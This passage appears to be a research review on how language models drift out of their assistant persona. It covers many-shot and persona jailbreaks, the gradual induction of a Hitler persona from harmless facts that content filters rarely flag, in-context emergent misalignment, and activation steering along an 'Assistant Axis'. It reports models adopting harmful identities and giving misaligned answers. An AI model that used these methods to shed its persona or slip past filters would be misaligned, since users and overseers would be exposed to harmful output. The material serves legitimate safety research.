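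The formula also has only two hypotheses, the persona and everything else. That suits an attack with a chosen target, but a drifting conversation has no set target. If the Assistant has a prior of 98% and ten other characters have 0.2% each, a conversation that favours each of the ten over the Assistant by a factor of 49 lowers the Assistant's probability to 50% but raises each of the others to only 5%. The model has then largely left the Assistant without settling on another character, and a formula fitted to any one of the ten would miss this.

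*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) revisits the persona questionnaires and reads the belief from the activations instead of the yes-or-no answers. It treats the belief as weights over several personas, not just two hypotheses, and these weights shift towards one persona as that persona's statements accumulate. It reports that its results also hold at the layer Bigelow and colleagues used. Personas can also overlap, so a push meant for one may move its neighbours too, which the two-hypothesis formula leaves out. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model's beliefs about emotions while it reads stories, where steering towards sadness also changed the belief in anger.

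The steering term holds only in part. Steering worked in one layer or a few neighbouring ones, and it had no clear effect on phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the belief non-linearly, or that their method of finding the direction failed. In other models, the effect broke down at large steering strengths, and the answers drifted towards 50/50 even after many examples.

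When scaled to equal length, steering directions extracted from prompts that already contained examples had less effect than one extracted from a single question. Even one example in the prompt noticeably changed the direction. If examples and steering moved exactly the same quantity, the directions should agree more closely.

### Where the sigmoid and the power law part

Anil and colleagues' power law and the belief dynamics model give similar curves over a moderate range of examples but differ at both ends. In the belief dynamics model, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the persona's answer is ln(1 + e^(−L)). When L is far below zero, this is nearly −L, so in the invented example the NLL starts at about 4 and at first falls linearly with the square root of N. When L is well above zero, the NLL is close to e^(−L), which shrinks faster than any power law.

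A power law with C = 3.24 and an exponent of 0.37 matches the invented persona's sigmoid after one example and after 16. In between they stay fairly close. After four examples, the power law gives 14% and the sigmoid 8%. They differ more after 64 examples, when the power law gives 49% and the sigmoid 92%. After 256, the power law gives only 65%, while the sigmoid gives more than 99.9%. With no examples, the power law breaks down but the sigmoid gives the prior, 1.8%, so the belief dynamics model is the more natural starting point for ordinary conversations.

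Choosing between the formulas would take careful measurements of the tail on a logarithmic scale. Correlations between probabilities aren't enough, because they barely distinguish 99% from 99.99%. The straight lines that Anil and colleagues found on logarithmic plots favour the power law over the range they measured. Averaging also complicates the comparison, because the prompts that switch latest dominate an average NLL. An average of sigmoids with different crossover points can therefore look much more like a power law than any one of them does.

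The two formulas are not really independent, either. To derive the discount, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the NLL of the n-th example follows a power law and sum it over N examples, which gives growth as N^(1−α). But the finished formula implies an NLL that doesn't follow a power law.

An exact Bayesian learner could not follow a slow power law for long. If the persona predicts every example with certainty, as they assume, the total NLL over any number of examples cannot exceed minus the logarithm of the prior, which is about 4 here, whereas the sum of a power law with an exponent below 1 grows without limit. The discount in the formula therefore measures a departure from Bayes' rule, and calling the whole formula Bayesian is generous.

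### A model as a mixture of characters

An older theoretical argument does without the discount. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and w is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. Any distribution over text can be split this way, so the equation alone doesn't constrain the model. The constraint comes from assuming that each sentence of ill-behaved text favours the ill-behaved part by at least β on the log scale, on average. A prompt of such sentences then reweights the mixture as Bayes' rule would, and the limit on good behaviour falls along a sigmoid centred at ln(1/w)/β sentences. This is the crossover point of the belief dynamics model with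 b = −ln(1/w), g = β and α = 0.

The main theorem follows from this. For any nonzero w, however small, some prompt brings out the ill-behaved part, and the necessary prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Making that part a thousand times rarer adds 6.9 to ln(1/w), so with β = 5 an attacker would need about one and a half more sentences.

Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the idea with a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. From the fitted constants, they estimated a crossover at about three sentences, and the original model's behaviour changed at a similar length. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The model's answers either took on the disagreeable character or tried to avoid it, as one would expect from a mixture.

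The most interesting theorem for drift says that a user must supply more bad text in a conversation than in a single prompt, by an amount proportional to everything the model has written. This is because the model's early replies most likely come from the well-behaved part of the mixture, and they become evidence for that part once they are in the prompt. With the constants measured for disagreeableness, the guarantee requires roughly one and a half extra sentences from the user for each sentence the model writes. By this reasoning, each turn of an ordinary conversation should make the Assistant more stable. If the model still drifts with a friendly user, either something in the user's messages must outweigh the evidence from the model's replies, or the mixture picture is incomplete.

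Arora and colleagues work with a similar mixture. In their Bayesian scaling law, each example has probability P⁺ under the right task and P⁻ under the others, and the two groups of tasks have priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. An efficiency constant K allows for examples that carry more or less information than one full update. The log-odds of the right task after n examples are:

ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·ln(P⁺/P⁻)

Under this law, the evidence grows in direct proportion to n, and the probability of the next example rises towards P⁺, which may be less than 1. The law fitted large models about as well as the power law did, so those measurements don't show whether each example adds the same amount of evidence or less than the one before. Arora and colleagues conclude that their data are compatible with a Bayesian reading, but they explicitly do not claim to have proved it.

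In a toy setting, they trained small networks from scratch on text from five artificial sources in equal proportions, so they knew the true priors. The fitted priors were also roughly equal. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the power law).

Then they fine-tuned the networks on one of the five sources. A small amount of this training moved the fitted prior sharply towards that source but left the networks' knowledge of the other four mostly intact. Examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed sources back, as they did with harmful behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed the toy networks' knowledge, so post-training can alter the evidence term as well as the prior. After enough of this paired training, all the formulas fitted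 worse.

Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large for the safety-trained chat model as for the pre-trained one. They conjecture that training may have made the bad character both rarer and easier to recognise, though they tested only two behaviours and used stand-ins for the model's real components. In the belief dynamics model, doubling both the initial log-odds and the evidence, to b = −8 and g = 1.6, leaves the crossover at 25 examples. In that case, the training would give no protection against this attack.

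### Does the updating obey Bayes' rule?

An S-shaped curve is weak evidence that a model follows Bayes' rule, because many processes produce one. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property, which is a consequence of the rule. For example, if a model sees results for 50 of the 100 patients in a clinical trial and has to invent the rest, its prediction for patient 51 should equal its average prediction for patient 100 across all the results it might invent in between. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so they shouldn't change the model's expectations on average.

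By the same property, a Bayesian model with a 1.8% belief in another persona can't raise that figure on average by reading its own replies. A reply that happens to fit the persona makes the next one more likely to fit, so some conversations would drift toward it, but others would become more firmly Assistant-like, and the average would remain 1.8%. Feedback from a model's own replies can therefore explain why a few conversations drift far, but not why most conversations of a given kind drift in the same direction. If most do, either the user's messages supply the evidence or the model breaks Bayes' rule.

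Falck and colleagues found that models do break it. They gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models sequences of coin flips, random numbers or invented patients, and had the models continue them. After 50 coin flips, continuations of 25 more mostly passed the test, with GPT-4 the main exception, but continuations of 100 failed much more often. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the random numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed on the patients. In some models the uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should as the data grew. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They deliberately chose simple artificial tasks, and they note that a small chance of error at every step adds up over a long continuation.

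Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied long attack prompts, replied in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. The average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt at the start removed most of the shift. They regard the martingale violation as largely temporary in ordinary question answering, though they note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. These results suggest that a model's probabilities soon stop shifting in response to its own answers, which would make self-feedback an unlikely cause of drift that lasts for dozens of turns. But the answers were single letters, and a long emotional reply gives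 the model much more to react to.

Other tests suggest that models update in roughly the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models start with skewed expectations about a coin but then update broadly as they should. In the belief dynamics model, this means b is off but the evidence term is sound. Observed flips also outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias. If personas work the same way, a hundred replies in one character could override an instruction to play another, although Anil and colleagues found that a short warning outweighed 205 examples.

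*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models are more consistent with the theorem. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes overall that language models violate it when they revise beliefs in context.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an actual conversation. It covered seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one task the models saw 100 coin flips, one per turn, and predicted the next. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became far too confident, moving towards 0% or 100% when the evidence supported about 75%. The larger models' overconfidence fits how quickly Llama-3.1-70B took on personas, and it suggests that g can be too large as well as too small.

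Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips in a single prompt. The small models' predictions could differ visibly between the two formats, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. In another task, models judging who was at fault in a personal conflict leaned more towards the person telling the story when they talked with that person than when they only read the same account. Many-shot attacks arrive in one prompt and drift happens over many turns, so constants fitted to the attacks may be wrong for conversations even if the formula holds for both.

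## Do harmless facts and ordinary talk add up as evidence in the same way?

Bigelow and colleagues prompted models with answers that displayed the trait they wanted to induce. Ordinary conversation rarely displays such traits, so if drift comes from accumulated evidence, most of that evidence must be harmless in itself. In a February 2026 blog post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested whether harmless text can change a model's persona.

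### Harmless facts about one man

Berczi and colleagues filled the prompt with questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite music, daily habits and birthplace. No single answer identifies him, and none is ethical or political. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on such facts can make it take on his identity in unrelated conversations, which researchers call weird generalisation. Berczi and colleagues instead kept the weights fixed and varied only the number of facts in the prompt.

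The model was given the facts and then asked one of ten questions, each in a separate conversation. Five asked for biographical details, such as the speaker's name and year of birth. The other five were unrelated to the facts, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Each question was asked 20 times, so every point on either curve is based on 100 answers. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the biographical answers matched Hitler's and scored the others for alignment from 0 to 100.

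Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's details as its own half the time after about six facts and nearly always after 15. As that rate rose, its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53. Berczi and colleagues also report a score of 20% to 30% at 32 facts and don't reconcile the two figures. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to about 74, because many of those questions have little to do with Hitler's views. GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score only fell to between 70% and 80%.

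The identity curve is S-shaped, and the belief dynamics model fits it well. An invented example shows how harmless facts can produce this shape. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to 1 against the speaker being Hitler, and each fact is 50 times as likely to come from him as from an assistant making up a life story. The odds are 200 to 1 against after one fact, 4 to 1 against after two, and 12.5 to 1 in favour after three. The low prior applies only once, but each new fact multiplies the odds again. The rival explanation, that the model should answer one question oddly and otherwise remain the Assistant, needs a separate assumption for each fact. Berczi and colleagues call this a Bayesian Occam's razor.

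Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples, although fine-tuning on the same data had changed models in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these prompts had no effect because the model needs a coherent character, well represented in pre-training, to switch to. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but another of their tests is consistent with it. In the Terminator films, the robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With 32 examples, Llama gave evil answers about 30% of the time when the prompt was set in 1984, compared with 2% to 8% for 1995. GPT-4.1 reached 44% after a single example, although it had been the more resistant model in the Hitler test.

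The number of facts needed varies by model. Qwen3 Next 80B needed more than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. Kim, Berczi and Ududec later extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models, and identity adoption passed 50% within three to ten facts. The models fully adopted harmless figures with almost no misalignment, but when they adopted harmful figures, they gave those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time. The harm therefore comes from the particular character adopted, as the persona selection model predicts. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts containing facts, compared with 24% to 33% for direct instructions to the same effect.

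### Evidence that counts only in its own setting

In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed the facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary replies, such as an AI explaining that it has no birthplace. They put tags around only the Hitler facts. The model answered as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the same tags, and stayed closer to the normal assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the ordinary replies reversed the result.

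The belief dynamics model has no term for this, because it gives each persona a single log-odds that all the evidence feeds into. The language model here seems to have kept two, one for each format. The same thing happened with a version of GPT-4.1 that Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned to adopt Hitler's persona only when the tags were present. Ordinary replies with tags lowered how often it identified as Hitler from 60% to 0%, but ordinary replies without tags raised it to 72%.

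If models also separate evidence by subject or mood, the Assistant's replies during spreadsheet work may do little to prevent drift when the user starts to talk about grief. A change of subject could also end drift without cancelling the evidence that caused it. Berczi and colleagues did not test changes of subject, and a pair of tags is a much clearer signal than a change of mood.

Within one setting, contrary evidence weakened a persona, but how much depended on the prior. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts without tags, then put ordinary AI replies in its prompt. These replies recovered 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. In the early versions, the first four to eight ordinary replies made the model adopt Hitler's identity more often. Berczi and colleagues think this happened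 because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data, which outweighed the content of the replies until there were more of them.

### Is the model only playing along?

One reader of the post tried to replicate the result with 15 facts in a single message to Llama 3.3 70B. The model responded that someone seemed to be putting together a profile of a person, and it discussed that person's likely views instead of answering as Hitler. The reader suspected that the original result was implicit instruction following, in which the model treats the prompt as an implied request to play a role and follows it.

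In reply, Berczi and colleagues conceded that models are largely role-playing when a prompt induces a persona. The models infer that the user wants a particular persona and work out which one from the facts. Berczi and colleagues argued that this is still persona selection, since many models take on the character's typical behaviour as well as the name. Prompting may differ from fine-tuning only in whether the model represents itself as acting.

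The objection matters for drift. If the model takes the facts as a hint about what the user wants, the experiment is much more like the broker conversation, where the user asked for a role, than the companion conversation that Lu and colleagues recorded, where nobody did. A good fit to the sigmoid doesn't help decide whether the objection is right, because the probability that the user wants a certain role could rise along the same curve as the probability that the speaker is a certain person.

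Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a persona changes what the model represents as true in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used the same kind of facts on Llama 3.3 70B, for ten historical figures and five generic characters from past eras. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using the model's activations, and applied it to false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. With the facts in the prompt, the probe scored these statements as somewhat less false than other false claims on the same topics, but not as true. The researchers conclude that prompts, facts and ordinary persona fine-tuning change what the model says but have little effect on what it represents as true.

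Fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifted the probe's scores much more than fine-tuning on a historical character did. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, the medical advice raised the scores of falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them by 0.28. Fine-tuning on a historical character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by 0.05. When challenged, a model trained on a character defended those beliefs only 14% of the time, and it often took the claim back while still speaking in character. The probe could be tracking how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether it is true, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge.

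*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) measures the depth of a persona through the model's behaviour, scoring how firmly the model holds the identity and how far its behaviour moves towards harm. It uses 30 test items for each combination of model, character and method, and the characters were Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. With facts in the prompt, GPT-4.1 readily gave Voldemort's name, but it dropped the role under pressure and refused a question about silencing journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it answered that question in character. Facts in the prompt hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the scores rest on eight samples per test, and some early findings disappeared when the group made its questions less leading.

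They found no case where behaviour moved far towards harm while the identity remained weak. This may only reflect what they tested, since every case started from a character that somebody had already identified, so a conversation might still slide into harm without a recognisable new character. One of the characters, Spiral, is closer to drift. It is a distinctive voice that other people had described in GPT-4o, and a short seed text was enough to bring it out. The identity score was 0.81 out of 1, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 out of 100 on one alignment test. A model can therefore change its voice and self-description a lot with almost no change in its values, and *ContextEcho* mainly reports this kind of drift.

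### The model's own replies

Log-odds can also track an ordinary conversation, if the model's own replies count as evidence alongside the user's messages. Let L be the log-odds of some other persona against the Assistant after n turns:

L = b + (u₁ + r₁) + (u₂ + r₂) + … + (uₙ + rₙ)

Here b is the log-odds at the start, uᵢ is the evidence in the user's i-th message, and rᵢ is the evidence in the model's reply to it:

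r = ln [P(reply | other persona) / P(reply | Assistant)]

While the Assistant is writing, r averages −D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one could distinguish the two personas by such replies. D is never negative, so the Assistant's replies on average make the other persona less likely. If the other persona starts writing, its replies make that persona more likely, and the drift speeds up.

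Ordinary task talk should therefore stabilise the Assistant, as in Wolf and colleagues' mixture model. Suppose the log-odds of the other persona start at b = −4, each Assistant reply lowers them by 0.1, and the user's requests for help with a spreadsheet favour neither persona. After 20 turns the log-odds are −6, and the odds against the other persona have risen from 55 to 1 to about 400 to 1. The user then turns to a subject on which each message adds 0.3, a net gain of 0.2 per turn. The log-odds now take 30 turns to reach zero, compared with 20 if the user had started with that subject. In general, if each reply subtracts D and each later message adds u, m turns of task talk delay the crossover by m·D/(u − D) turns. If u is smaller than D, the Assistant stays in place however long the conversation lasts.

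A single reply that the other persona is about seven times as likely to write as the Assistant adds 2 to the log-odds, which cancels 20 ordinary replies. This assumes that pieces of evidence simply add up. Early task talk would protect the Assistant even more if later evidence counts for less, as in the belief dynamics model. It would protect the Assistant less if the language model keeps separate beliefs for separate settings, as in the tag experiment. *ContextEcho* reports drift in long coding sessions, which is hard to reconcile with any form of the prediction that task talk protects the Assistant, unless something other than evidence is moving the models.

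The size of D in a real conversation is unknown, but Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, found that even meaningless replies can carry information about a persona. He prompted a model to be either aligned or misaligned in one area of safety, such as medical advice, and had it answer questions in that area. He then asked it nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle under some condition, and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. The leanings differed between the two personas. He put the questions that separated them best into a new conversation, along with the answers that one persona favoured.

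With Mistral Small 24B, answers from the misaligned persona made unsafe advice more likely in the new conversation than random answers to the same questions did. The effect also spread from one area of safety to others. The questions were identical, so the information could only have come from the sequence of yes and no answers. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes this to a drive for self-consistency, in which a model acts on whatever persona fits the behaviour already in its context.

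The experiment shows that the information exists, but not that it affects ordinary conversations. Radmard chose the most revealing questions and measured the probability of prewritten answers, not the advice the model gave. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were less consistent, and only the answers collected after medical advice affected every area. With Mistral, the effect reversed when he removed the persona prompt while collecting the yes-or-no answers, so that only the dangerous advice remained in the context. He suggests that the model may adopt a defensive persona in response to unexplained bad advice, which would make one slip less likely to lead to another.

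### Bad replies without an invitation to continue

Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Afonin and colleagues' finding that bad examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training. Afonin and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to put the context first strengthen the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that such prompts both show harmful text and invite the model to continue it, because they end with an empty space for the assistant's next answer.

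One experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight reckless answers about finance or extreme sports, either as the assistant's examples or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 broader questions. Presenting the answers as examples raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, while presenting them as documents left the rate below 1%. The gap remained on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger or medicine.

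In the version closest to a conversation, the eight reckless answers appeared as the model's own earlier turns in a real multi-turn history. With a neutral final message, Gemini and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies between 0% and 4.8% of the time. When the final message asked the model to keep to the earlier pattern, the rate rose by roughly 45 points in Gemini and reached 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports in Grok. The same request had no effect when the earlier text was safe. When the reckless text came from a tool instead of from Grok's own turns, Grok gave misaligned replies less than 2% of the time, even with the request.

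So eight bad replies in a conversation's history hardly affect answers to unrelated questions by themselves, which makes it unlikely that a slip or two would grow into general harmfulness on its own. The replies might still affect the answer to the next question on the same subject, which is what usually follows in a conversation, and Liu and colleagues did not set out to measure that. A user can also invite the model to continue in the same way without meaning to. Someone who tells the model that its last few messages were the first honest ones, and asks it to go on like that, is making nearly the same request as the experimenters.

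The effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, and a set of smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the effect for finance was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as refusals increased. Neither the power law nor the sigmoid predicts this decline. Liu and colleagues note that simple instruction following would explain their results, since a model that follows harmful behaviour will act harmfully, while one that follows safe behaviour will not.

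### Beliefs that move during reading and debate

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied something closer to everyday use. They asked a model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked again. In some tasks, another model argued with it for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a borderline request, in an open debate or with a set persuasion technique. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by political writers or researched them on the web, then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column shows results for the technique of supplying relevant facts.

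| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

Some answers to a question with two options will change by chance, but the models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text they read. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks where the choice of tool implied a position, such as plastic or reusable utensils. These choices changed by 40.6% for GPT-5 after a debate, though the changes were not always in proportion to those in stated positions.

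Stated positions changed in the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, but the tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer reading of two conservative books generally produced larger shifts, while any shift from two progressive books came early. An S-shaped curve could describe the first pattern and perhaps the second, but so could many other curves.

If each relevant sentence were a separate piece of evidence, removing the most relevant ones should reduce the shift. In a smaller test with Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of these sentences per topic, and the shift grew about as often as it shrank. Giving the models only those sentences did not reliably reproduce the shift either. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than its specific information. This is compatible with a model inferring what sort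 of speaker belongs with such a text, but they measured opinions rather than character, and a model can be persuaded by a good argument without leaving the Assistant persona.

### How a conversation differs from a prompt full of examples

In a many-shot attack, all the examples support the same persona. The evidence in a conversation is mixed, because the model's own replies mostly support the Assistant even when the user's messages do not. Even the harmless facts about Hitler were written as first-person answers, as if the assistant were already speaking as someone else. A real Assistant would have said that it has no birthplace, and Berczi and colleagues used replies of this kind as contrary evidence.

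User messages also differ from demonstrations because they show what the user is like, and the model would have to infer what kind of speaker usually answers such a person. A model trained on millions of dialogues could plausibly do this, but none of these experiments isolates that inference. The persuasion experiments come closest, but in them the user was arguing for a position rather than making ordinary conversation.

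Most conversations have far fewer turns than the dozens or hundreds of examples Anil and colleagues needed for many of their results, but this difference matters less than it seems. Three to ten facts were enough to bring out a well-known figure, so a short conversation could contain enough evidence if the other persona were familiar and the messages pointed clearly towards it. A devoted confidant is a stock character in fiction, so it may be easier to bring out than a nineteenth-century bird-watcher.

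Attackers can put their examples in any order, but each message in a conversation depends on the one before. When a user responds warmly to a warm reply, the response adds little new information, so a formula that adds up independent pieces of evidence would count the same warmth twice.

None of these groups fitted the power law or the sigmoid to natural conversations. Berczi and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to planted facts, and Geng and colleagues plotted shifts over two to ten rounds without fitting a formula in their main text. For a proper fit, researchers would need to measure the probability of the other persona after every turn in many conversations of the same kind. They would also have to separate u from r. They could do this by replaying a drifting conversation with the same user messages but with the model's replies rewritten in the Assistant's usual style. If the drift disappeared,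 the model's own replies would be driving it, and if it continued, the user's messages would be.

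## How is a persona located inside a model, and where do persona attacks move it?

The belief dynamics model estimates a persona's log-odds from a model's answers. If researchers could also read the persona from the model's activations, they could track an attack and an ordinary conversation on the same scale. Lu and colleagues proposed such a scale in January 2026, in a paper that later appeared at ICML. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, and Llama 3.3 70B.

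### Building the Assistant Axis

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from evaluators and tutors to ghosts and leviathans, each with five system prompts telling a model to play it. They also generated 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each of the three models answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Each model also answered the questions as itself, under four neutral system prompts and with no system prompt, for another 1,200 answers.

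A model told to play a ghost may do so completely, call itself an AI while sounding a little ghostly, or ignore the role. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort answers into these three groups and discarded the third. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over every token of the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play, to get the role vectors. Each vector averages over answers to many questions, so most of what is particular to a single question cancels out, leaving what the answers in that role have in common.

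They compared the role vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Gemma, the first four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among 448 role vectors. Reaching 70% took eight directions in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first direction had nearly the same meaning in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second direction was similar in Qwen and Llama, running roughly from collective beings, such as hives and swarms, to individuals, but it was different in Gemma. By the third direction, the models had little in common.

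The analysis used only role-playing answers, so Lu and colleagues could check where the default Assistant fell on directions it had not helped to define. On the first, it lay 3% of the range from the end, beside the consultants. On the other nine they checked, it was well inside the range, at least 27% from either end. They then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a difference of two averages:

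Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully played role vectors)

The difference of averages can be calculated at any layer. At the middle layer of each model, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71, or an angle of less than 45 degrees. That is close in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for other models because the first component is not guaranteed to always have this meaning.

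The first component may partly reflect the procedure. The analysis included partly played roles, in which the model still calls itself an AI, alongside fully played ones. A direction from "still an AI" to "entirely someone else" could therefore dominate even if the roles had little else in common. This is less of a worry because Lu and colleagues repeated the work with persona vectors for 240 character traits, and the first component again resembled a scale of likeness to the Assistant. It ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

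Activations also contain more than persona. Across 18,777 replies from a public collection of real chats, all the role directions together explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects subject matter and sentence structure.

### The axis in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The cosine similarity between their English axis and the published one was 0.964, almost as high as the 0.969 between two runs of their procedure. The axis therefore doesn't depend on one list of characters.

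The axis varies with language. Across 30 other languages, its similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise does not explain the Swahili figure, because two separately extracted Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886. However, GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts without human checks, so poor translations may explain part of the difference. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one, and their default Assistant lay farther from the Assistant end of the English axis.

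Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. At the Assistant end, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. The axis may therefore separate advisory from literary prose as well as one character from another. If so, a falling projection could sometimes reflect a change of style.

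### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has been through pre-training only. They used its activations on answers that the post-trained version had written. The first three components had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained version, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99.

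The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both versions processed the same text and post-training starts from the base model's weights, so their average activations would probably be similar for almost any text. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes a consultant's prose from a bard's, but it doesn't show that the base model contains an Assistant.

In a second, more informative test, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions for each opening and steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more friendliness and kindness, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. They conclude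 that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This agrees with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that trait directions appear very early in pre-training.

Anthropic's summary for general readers says the axes extracted from the base and post-trained versions looked very similar. The paper supports a narrower claim, that the direction has a related meaning before post-training, because it compares components only in Gemma and its steering test uses the axis from the post-trained models.

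### Steering towards the Assistant and away from it

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually take on these roles while still calling themselves an AI. They asked each model introspective questions, such as what its name was, and added a multiple of the axis to its activations at every token.

Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but under steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters. Llama changed identity most readily and took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. Under very strong steering, the models often wrote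 theatrical, mystical prose. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes other characters more likely without determining which one appears, which is another reason to expect problems with a formula that has only two hypotheses.

The jailbreak test used 1,100 persona attacks from a collection by Shah and colleagues (2023), covering 44 categories of harm. These attacks had drawn harmful answers about 65% to 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when the questions were asked alone. A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200, so grading errors cannot explain a gap this large.

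Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still answered, but with harmless content. For example, Llama, playing an environmental extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks before steering and boycotts after it. Steering away from the Assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, though the rate was already high, and the text deteriorated at large steering strengths.

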